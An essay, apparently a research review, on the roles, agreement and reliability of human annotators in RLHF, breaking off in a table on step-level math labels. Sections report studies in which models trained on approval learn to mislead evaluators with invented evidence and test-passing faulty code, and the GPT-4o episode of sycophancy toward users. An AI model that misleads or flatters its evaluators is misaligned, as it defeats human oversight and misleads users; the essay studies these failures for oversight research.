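A developer who asks people for labels has to decide what those labels should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

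Suppose a woman with a terminal illness asks a chatbot whether she should request assisted dying, which is legal where she lives. Reply A explains who qualifies and how to apply. Reply B says little about the procedure and encourages her to talk to a palliative care team first. An annotator has to pick one of the replies, and how they should choose depends on their role.

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
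|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who annotates | People likely to judge as the designers would | Lawyers for the eligibility rules, doctors for the medical claims | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample of the public |
| What to ask | Which reply fits company policy better? | Given what you know, is this account of the law correct? | Would most people here find this reply appropriate? | Should the chatbot be able to give this reply? |
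| How to validate | Compare labels with the designers' own | Check whether experts agree | Check the sample, not agreement | Check the sample and the procedure, not agreement |
| How to combine | Majority | Majority | Keep the share on each side | A fair voting rule, often majority |
| What counts as an error | A choice the designers would reject | A false statement about the law or the illness | A wrong picture of how opinion divides | An unfair procedure, not an unpopular vote |

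The last row follows from Coyne's definitions, though he doesn't say what counts as an error in each case. A majority vote also has a different justification in each column. If five lawyers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time. That calculation doesn't apply to a question without a right answer, where a majority vote can only be a fair way to decide.

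Projects have used more than one of these roles. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened labelers partly by how often the labelers agreed with them. The same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as the evidence model. Many annotation instructions leave the role unclear. If one annotator follows company policy, another follows her conscience and a third follows his neighbors' views, we can learn little about the replies from their disagreement.

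Coyne recommends dividing the task and choosing a role for each part. For the question about assisted dying, lawyers could check the eligibility rules, the developer could set the tone, and a representative panel could decide whether a chatbot should encourage either course. Someone must still decide how much each part counts, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the question of roles again.

Phan's traceable experts are suited to only some of these parts. A palliative care doctor's credentials are a good reason to trust her about prognosis and pain relief, but they don't make her a representative of the public.

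### Whether a model could take the annotator's place

If annotators only extend the designers' judgment, the role doesn't require a person. A model that predicts the designers' choices better than a hired labeler does would be the better annotator, and the designers can measure this on cases they have labeled themselves. High average accuracy isn't enough, because the model being trained can learn to give answers that the annotator misjudges, as Zhou's experiments with model judges showed. The designers would therefore have to keep labeling new answers throughout training. They may also have no settled view of a hard case until they think about it, and until then there is no judgment to predict.

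If annotators provide evidence, an accurate model is as good as an equally accurate person. For a group of judges, accuracy is not enough, because their mistakes also have to differ. A developer also needs something to measure accuracy against, which could be the statute for the eligibility rules or a survey for a community's views. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fits a model's outputs to the recorded distribution of people's values on each question, so the model still depends on somebody having asked people those questions.

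Predicting a decision accurately does not give the predictor authority to make it. A pollster who predicted every election perfectly would still have no right to cancel the vote. Likewise, a model that predicts how a panel would vote on the two replies provides evidence about the panel, but the panel has not decided anything. On Coyne's account, annotators acquire authority if they are a random or representative group and the developer consents to their having it, and accuracy is not a condition.

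One reply is that models could represent a public better than any panel a developer could afford. A few hundred people can't vote on every answer in a training run, but a model of their views can predict how they would vote. One goal in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) is a model whose answers match the spread of views in a population. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Koster and colleagues that gives the reply some support. People played an economic game and voted on ways to redistribute the money. Neural networks learned to predict the votes, and a system trained on simulated votes found a policy that then won a majority among new players.

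This study shows that simulated voters can help find a policy that people will support. But real people cast the final votes, and without them the study would have produced only a forecast. Jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues, goes further. It predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item, and the developer chooses whose predictions count. Coyne classes it as an example of authority, which seems generous because the annotators never see the new item and the developer selects them.

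A model may also be unable to learn enough about a public from vote shares. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models so that the share preferring each reply matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They point out that many different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose Reply C covers both the procedure and palliative care, and consider two populations:

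- In one, half the people rank the replies A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A.
- In the other, equal numbers of people hold each of the six possible rankings.

In both populations, every comparison between two replies splits 50–50. In one, C is everyone's second choice, while in the other, a third of the people consider it the worst. We can't tell from vote shares alone whether C is an acceptable compromise, but we could from records of each person's choices.

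Under the authority model, an AI model can still stand in for people if they delegate the work to it, but predicting their judgments isn't enough. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, a representative group chooses principles and a model applies them to individual replies. The model's verdicts have whatever authority the group gave them, provided it applies the principles faithfully. If the developer can ignore the group, the exercise is only a poll. Presenting it as public control would make the developer appear less responsible for the results than it is, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

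### How often people agree

Agreement rates depend heavily on the task and on how researchers define agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of replies. Setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better reply on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

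Many of these disagreements were about taste. In samples of contested pairs, reply length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, and errors in the replies contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively.

In a smaller study, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of replies. Two students judging the same pair gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. The students also scored each reply separately, and the preference implied by a student's scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Changing the format altered verdicts about as often as changing the person did. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference", and 12% of all comparisons were outright reversals. Few pairs were highly contested in both formats, so disagreement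 depends on more than the pair itself.

Training annotators doesn't remove the differences either. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared a company's trained annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs. The groups agreed on 70% and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. Phan's figure for expert agreement on preference tasks is similar, at roughly 63%.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports much more disagreement. When 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. This figure counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement.

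Forcing people to choose can also make it look as if they disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had Malaysian participants mark each of three replies as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two replies had majority support. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

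The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared cultural views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported replies. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, and recording only a single winner would hide this.

### When there may be no preference to record

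*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether some labels express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked, so the wording of the question can change the answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in datasets where people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Since the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, they don't show how common such labels are.

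In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens with requests on other topics, but they show that wording can change a person's rating even when the stakes are high.

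These errors may not cancel out. Annotators with above-median inconsistency rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without having thought carefully, and filtering may remove people with more permissive views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also note that consistency checks miss annotators who differ in what they mean by a word such as "helpful" but apply their own meaning reliably.

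How a developer should treat inconsistent annotators depends on which of Coyne's roles they fill. If annotators extend the designers' judgment or provide evidence, dropping someone who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 is ordinary quality control. If they hold authority, dropping that person is closer to taking away the vote of someone who is entitled to change their mind. Repeating a small share of the items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would at least show the developer how stable the answers are.

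### What training does with a three-to-two split

Suppose five doctors compare replies A and B, and three prefer A. If the developer records only that A won, the reward model is trained as if A should always win. Training on this label raises the score gap $d$ in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is A's chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. Because $1-p$ never reaches zero, further training always widens the gap. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in DPO, where the implied gap tends to infinity if a preference is treated as certain.

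A soft label instead uses the vote share as the target. The push is then proportional to $0.6-p$, so it reaches zero when the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, which matches a 60–40 split.

| Gap between A and B | Predicted chance that A wins | Push from the majority label | Push from a target of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.41 | 60% | +0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.12 | −0.28 |
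| 5 | 99.3% | +0.007 | −0.39 |

In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops and other pairs also affect the scores, but it no longer reflects the vote. Training on the five votes one at a time gives the same average push as the soft label, so a developer only needs to keep the votes separate.

Soft labels are appropriate only for some questions. If five lawyers split 3–2 on a settled eligibility rule, some of them are wrong, and a target of 0.6 would train the model to treat the rule as uncertain. Five votes are also a small sample. If 60% of all doctors preferred option A to option B, most of a random group of five would still prefer B 32% of the time.

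Experiments partly support keeping the votes. In image classification, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that soft labels gave a lower calibration error than majority labels (0.019 against 0.082). But when each image had only a few annotators, training on individual votes worked better than training on soft labels.

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models with DPO on toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for using only the items on which all raters agreed. But averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. The gain over majority voting therefore doesn't show that developers have to keep individual judgments, since an average discards them too. These scores also don't measure how faithfully a model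 represented the raters' disagreement.

Recognizing new contested questions is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favored one reply about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's vote. Their reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each reply were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

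*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that matching the vote share exactly can also make a model's answers worse. It instead scales each update by $2\hat p-1$, where $\hat p$ is the majority's share of the vote. A 3–2 split gets a factor of 0.2, and an even split has no effect. This weakens the push toward the majority's answer but doesn't set a point where the push stops. The experiments used labels simulated by a language model, so they don't show how well the method handles disagreement among people.

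### The Rich Annotation Object

A soft label records how many doctors preferred each reply but not why. Phan proposes a fuller record, the Rich Annotation Object. In his example, five psychiatrists assess two replies to a user with suicidal thoughts. Three prefer the reply that puts immediate safety first, and two prefer the one that builds trust.

Each psychiatrist works alone to choose a reply, name the main consideration, state a level of confidence, explain the choice and suggest improvements. They see one another's anonymous assessments only after finishing their own. They then judge each colleague's reasoning and verdict separately, saying whether they agree or that they can't evaluate it. A psychiatrist who favors safety might accept a colleague's general case for building trust but reject it for a patient in immediate danger.

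The record then classifies the disagreement using Phan's categories, which include noise, differences in professional approach, borderline cases, limits of expertise, ambiguous prompts and differences in values. Several can apply at once. This classification could help a developer choose among Coyne's roles. The developer needs better labels if the disagreement is noise, but may need a wider group than five psychiatrists if it comes from a difference in values.

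It also creates a new way for a model to determine which judgments count. Phan expects software to do most of the classification and leaves open how much people should review. If a model classified the two dissenting judgments as noise and the developer dropped them, the model's classification would have determined the outcome, even though every original label came from a person.

### Training on the disagreement

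Phan argues that reinforcement learning may discard the disagreement even if the reward model represents it accurately. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the reward gap between the two replies and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the replies start out equally likely and the gap is about 0.41, $\beta = 1$ gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which preserves the 60–40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives reply A 98% of the time.

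His alternative for contested questions, fine-tuning on written answers, has two versions. One uses each expert's answer and reasons as a separate example, so that the training data covers the whole range of views. The other uses a single answer that explains the disagreement and when each approach applies. The single answer seems more useful to patients. A model that learned to give three doctors' advice 60% of the time and the other two doctors' advice 40% of the time would match the panel, but a patient who asked once might hear only one side.

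Reinforcement learning could also favor an answer that explains both sides, if the reward model scored it above either one-sided reply. Phan worries that the model would learn to sound uncertain whenever that earned a high score. He acknowledges a similar weakness in fine-tuning, where a model can learn stock phrases about experts disagreeing without learning when they do.

Phan cites Chen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a few examples can change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of how to handle illogical medical requests, and the share of such requests it rejected rose from 12% to 100% on cancer drugs that were not in the training data. Those requests had a clearly correct response, though, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to recognize questions on which experts would disagree.

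The main objection is still that nobody has tested the full proposal. The experiment by Ali and colleagues covers only the separate ratings, which came from members of the public who gave no reasons and did not review one another. Even if the complete record improved a model, a developer would need to know which parts helped, because giving reasons and reviewing peers take an expert far longer than voting. A useful trial would train otherwise identical models on votes alone, votes with reasons, and the complete record, then compare their answers to new questions for which a separate panel's disagreement is known.

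## When annotators are wrong, persuaded or helped by models

The argument for human anchoring depends on people catching many of the mistakes that models miss. There are four reasons to doubt that they do. A model's answers can become more persuasive to annotators through training, or draw on knowledge that annotators lack. Annotators can also get their answers from a model. And since models learn from human writing, they may repeat misconceptions that annotators held from the start.

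### Answers that win people over

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Experienced readers had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other task, engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a coding problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

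No person graded answers during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on earlier human judgments of arguments about these passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the coding task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

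| Task and reward | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Coding, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the reading task, someone who ignored the model and guessed would be wrong half the time. If half of a model's answers are right, people's error rate is $e = \tfrac12 f + \tfrac12(1-t)$, where $f$ and $t$ are the shares of wrong and right answers they accept. It follows that

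$$t - f = 1 - 2e$$

The rate at which people accept right answers, minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones, shows how well approval separates the two. Given that roughly half the answers in the reading task were right, this difference fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with general preferences as the reward. With the other reward it fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, so people had become more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

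The evaluators were still careful. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, but its faulty programs could still pass every test they wrote. The model trained on reading questions had learned to invent more convincing evidence and contradict itself less. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

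In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the reading experiment. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training, so in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models were never given the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by being more convincing.

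Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences after restoring the full passages, switching to a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved. Even so, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the missing text does not fully explain that earlier pattern. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but they did not retrain the coding model or repeat the human evaluations.

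The original percentages therefore aren't a good estimate of how much ordinary human feedback teaches models to mislead. They do show that people can lose the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when a model trains on an imitation of their judgment and has no way to find the right answer. Zhou's model judge failed under similar conditions, with a model that was usually wrong. A psychiatrist who grades advice about antidepressants without the patient's history lacks information needed to judge it, much like a reward model that wasn't given the passage.

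### What users reward

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

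Before the release, the new model did well on automated tests and a small group of users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and the company had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Both the misleading signal and the warning came from people. The signal came from users reacting to replies about their own lives and problems, and the warning came from testers who had spent a lot of time with each new model and knew the company's written standards for its behavior. The episode is a reason to distrust clicks, but it also suggests that experienced evaluators can notice a problem that automated tests miss.

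In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the appeal of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. In the other two, participants imagined being in the wrong in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Across the experiments, people rated the replies that took their side 9–15% higher in quality. Those replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

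Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can catch a mistake that models share, because the readers had no stake in the disputes and the models came from several developers. However, the comparison left out posts where the community had sided with the poster, and it treats the forum's verdict as correct.

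The person who asked for advice is a poor judge of whether it was good. A patient who wants to stop taking an antidepressant may prefer a reply that encourages stopping, so a developer would do better to ask a clinician who has no reason to want either answer.

### Errors in answers written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, comes close to meeting Phan's standard of traceable experts. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions. They submitted each question with an answer, a detailed explanation, and their name and institution. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions.

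Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) announced that the organizers had removed errors confirmed through a public bug bounty, but a later audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reported that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The organizers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

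In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many revisions corrected only the explanation. On questions where the wording or answer had been wrong, the corrections raised seven models' scores by 30 to 40 percentage points. Scores on the full benchmark rose by 8 to 12 points, which implies that these questions make up about a quarter of it.

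In one of the faulty questions, a language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. The second model accepts a token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{second}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The answer is exactly 1, because the two probabilities are then equal. The author originally answered "less than 1", having in mind small numerical differences between the computing routines that the two models would run. The explanation showed the reasoning behind this mistake, which is a practical benefit of asking experts for reasons.

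These error rates don't show how often experts are wrong in general, because the organizers accepted only questions that leading models failed, which raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models give the expected answer to 760 of the 950 sound questions but only two of the faulty ones. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and 48 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 20%. HLE's filter was about as strict, passing roughly 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. A developer who sends experts only the questions where their labels conflict with a model's answers will also collect a disproportionate share of the experts' mistakes.

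Among the questions that failed the first review, Zhai and colleagues could usually decide whether a mathematics or biology answer was right, but they left about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers unresolved in engineering, the humanities and several other fields. They revised questions only in fields where others could reliably reproduce the verdict. Experts had the most trouble certifying answers in some of the fields where programs are also least able to check them.

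### When the model outperforms the annotator

Even if an annotator's skill stays the same, the value of their objections falls as the model improves. Suppose an annotator correctly judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the model gives 1,000 answers.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 320 | 120 | 73% |
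| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

When the model is right 95% of the time, more than four in five objections are mistaken. A developer who treats every objection as correct would replace many right answers with wrong ones.

Training on such labels can still help if the annotator's errors are random. As with any other verifier, consistent errors are worse, because the model learns to repeat them even if it could answer correctly before training.

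Errors in an answer key also limit what a benchmark can measure. If about a quarter of HLE's questions are faulty, a model that answered everything correctly might score only about 75% against the original key, or somewhat higher if some of the faulty questions have bad wording but correct keys. For a model near that level, further gains on the original questions are hard to interpret.

### Critiques and debate

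The main response to both persuasion and limited competence is to have models help annotators. A critic model can point out possible faults, or two models can argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize code. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

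In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer reading comprehension questions from QuALITY without reading the passage. Two models argued for different answers and could quote the passage, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. People were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Wen and colleagues used judgments of arguments from this experiment, but their reward model had neither the passage nor an opposing argument, so it couldn't check the arguments as people had been able to.

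Debate can also help when people start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that people judged COVID-19 claims about 10% more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single model. Debate can help model judges too. Zhou cites Kenton and colleagues (2024), who found that a weak judge supervising stronger models did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser.

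It is less clear that assistance works against a model that has learned to mislead its evaluators. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assisted evaluation didn't test it on subtle, misleading errors. Debate also requires at least one debater that can identify the mistake. If both debaters are copies of a model that has no information about a new drug interaction, neither will mention it, and the psychiatrist will choose between two arguments that omit it.

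Help from a model makes an annotator's judgment less independent, and how much less depends on when the help arrives. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors, of which an unaided person would catch 40 and a model critic 60. If their mistakes are unrelated and the person works first, together they catch about 76, because they both miss only 24% (0.6 × 0.4). If the person sees the critique first and checks only the faults it mentions, they can't catch more than 60. A developer can keep most of the benefit by recording the person's own verdict before showing the critique, then asking whether they want to change it.

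Zhai and colleagues' revision of HLE shows how hard it is to measure this loss. Several models answered each question eight times, and reviewers used the results to help find faulty keys. Two outside teams of experts then proposed corrections separately, and internal experts chose the final version, sometimes with further suggestions from models. The procedure is careful, but the models' higher scores on the corrected questions don't prove that the corrections are right, because scores would also have risen if reviewers leaned toward the models' answers. To separate the two effects, Zhai and colleagues could have had another group of experts correct a random sample without seeing any model output. Reviewers are also less likely to recheck a wrong key that matches the models' answers, because it looks sound.

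### Labels that come from a model

Annotators can also get help that the developer doesn't know about. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarizing task when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. But the summaries of workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the important details.

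That reduction affects a panel's majority vote more than it affects individual answers. If each of five annotators has a 30% chance of copying the same model's answer, copied votes form a majority on 16% of items. At 15%, they do so on fewer than 3%. The 30% and 15% rates come from paid crowd workers writing text in 2023, when far fewer people used AI. Experts may behave differently, and copying is harder to detect when annotators only click on the better reply.

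An annotator who is openly shown a model's suggestion may also change their answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 annotators on tasks with several plausible answers. Seeing a model's suggested labels made annotators more confident but not faster, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. If a developer then tests the same model against those labels, the model will seem more accurate than it is.

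Telling people that a suggestion comes from an AI may make them trust it less without making it less persuasive. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, two groups of participants received the same AI-written replies, but one group believed that a person had written them. The group that believed an AI had written them trusted it less and rated the replies lower, but a flattering reply changed their opinion of their own behavior just as much. The participants were judging themselves, not labeling data, so the effect on annotators could be smaller.

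A more promising approach is to hide the suggestion until the annotator has submitted a judgment, as Phan proposes for colleagues' assessments. This doesn't stop an annotator from opening a chatbot in another window. HLE's difficulty filter offers some protection against that, because if an author copied an answer from one of the models used in the filter, that model's answer would match the answer key and the question would usually be rejected. But the filter also raises the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that pass, so the keys need a separate accuracy check.

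### Mistakes that people and models share

Even an annotator who works alone may make the same mistakes as a model. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2024) compared people and models on logic problems. Both reasoned more accurately when the logic agreed with what they already believed. Logic and belief conflict in the argument "all birds have wings, penguins have wings, therefore penguins are birds", whose conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since bats have wings too. On one puzzle, about which cards to turn over to test a rule, people did much worse than the larger models and made different mistakes.

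Sharma and colleagues (2023) found, according to Zhou, that both people and the reward models trained on their choices can prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one. This is unsurprising for a reward model, because it learns from human choices and has no other standard of quality.

HLE provides some evidence that experts and models make different mistakes. On questions with faulty wording or answers, models agreed with the original key only 8–20% of the time, so they rarely repeated the expert's mistake. However, much of this results from the selection rule, because the organizers had rejected any question for which the models of the time gave the expected answer. That rule would have excluded any question on which the expert and those models made the same mistake, so HLE can't show how often such shared mistakes occur.

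People also make the same mistakes. In the coding task of Wen and colleagues, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63. People's verdicts correlated more strongly with the results of a program that ran only the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether the code was correct (0.49). Adding more students with the same habits would not have corrected these shared mistakes, and a model in training could learn to exploit them.

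How much human and model mistakes overlap evidently depends on the task. A developer can't use results from logic puzzles or coding to estimate how often psychiatrists and a model make the same mistakes about antidepressants. To find out, the developer could collect answers whose correctness is known from later evidence, such as a trial that followed patients who stopped the drugs and patients who continued. Psychiatrists and a model judge would assess the answers separately, and the developer would count how many of the model's misses the psychiatrists caught.

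### When a human label adds information

Suppose a model judge has accepted 1,000 answers, 950 right and 50 wrong. An annotator reviews them and makes 200 mistakes. The value of the review depends on how many of those mistakes are on the 50 wrong answers.

| Wrong answers the annotator also accepts | Right answers the annotator rejects | Accuracy of the answers that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 98.7% |
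| 30 of 50 | 170 of 950 | 96.3% |
| 50 of 50 | 150 of 950 | 94.1% |

The annotator is right 80% of the time in every row. In the first row, their review raises the accuracy of the accepted answers from 95% to 98.7%, even though their verdicts are less reliable than the model judge's acceptances. In the last row, they miss every error that the judge missed, and the accepted answers are slightly less accurate than with no review. The review stops helping when the annotator misses about 42 of the 50 errors, because they then accept wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

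A human label therefore adds information about correctness if, among the answers the model judge accepts, the person accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This can be true even when the person is less accurate than the judge. In that case, though, a developer should usually treat a rejection as a reason to investigate, since most rejections in this example are mistaken even in the best case.

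The condition has to hold for the model's current answers. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people could tell right answers from wrong ones before the model's training, but barely or not at all afterwards. A developer can check for this by regularly mixing recent answers of known correctness into the annotators' work. If annotators start to accept the wrong ones as often as the right ones, their labels no longer provide a useful reward, and the annotators need more time, better evidence or a different task.

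People are most likely to meet the condition when they have evidence that the model judge lacks. For example, a psychiatrist who has examined the patient and can follow what happens after a medication change knows things that appear in no training text. But if the psychiatrist spends three minutes on a persuasive reply and has no patient record, they have little to add to a good model, especially if both learned from the same guideline. Giving a verdict before seeing the model's can only help preserve a difference that already exists between the two.

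These conditions apply to labels that serve as evidence of what is correct. Persuasion remains a problem even when the developer only wants to know what a patient wants or what the public will accept. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a single flattering reply changed how people judged their own conduct, so it matters whether a developer asks people for their view before or after they see the model's answer.

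## Experiments that compare or combine human and model labels

A developer can find out what human labels add by training one model on human labels and another on model labels, then testing both. Most of these experiments are in mathematics, where researchers can check the results. Few change only the labels, so a difference in scores often has more than one possible explanation.

### Marking the steps of a solution

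A comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team in January 2025 concerned process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources:

- **People.** Annotators had marked the steps of solutions in PRM800K, a public dataset based on problems from the MATH benchmark.
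- **A model judge.** Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and marked every step as right or wrong.
- **Sampled completions.** Starting from each step, a model finished the solution eight times. The step counted as right if at least one completion reached the known final answer.

One test, ProcessBench, requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error and $b$ the share of sound solutions it passes, the score is

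$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This average stays low if either share is low, so a model can't do well by marking everything correct. In the other test, best-of-8, a separate model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the process reward model chose one, which was graded only on its final answer.

| Who labeled the steps | Training samples | Finding errors (average F1) | Best-of-8 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
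| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
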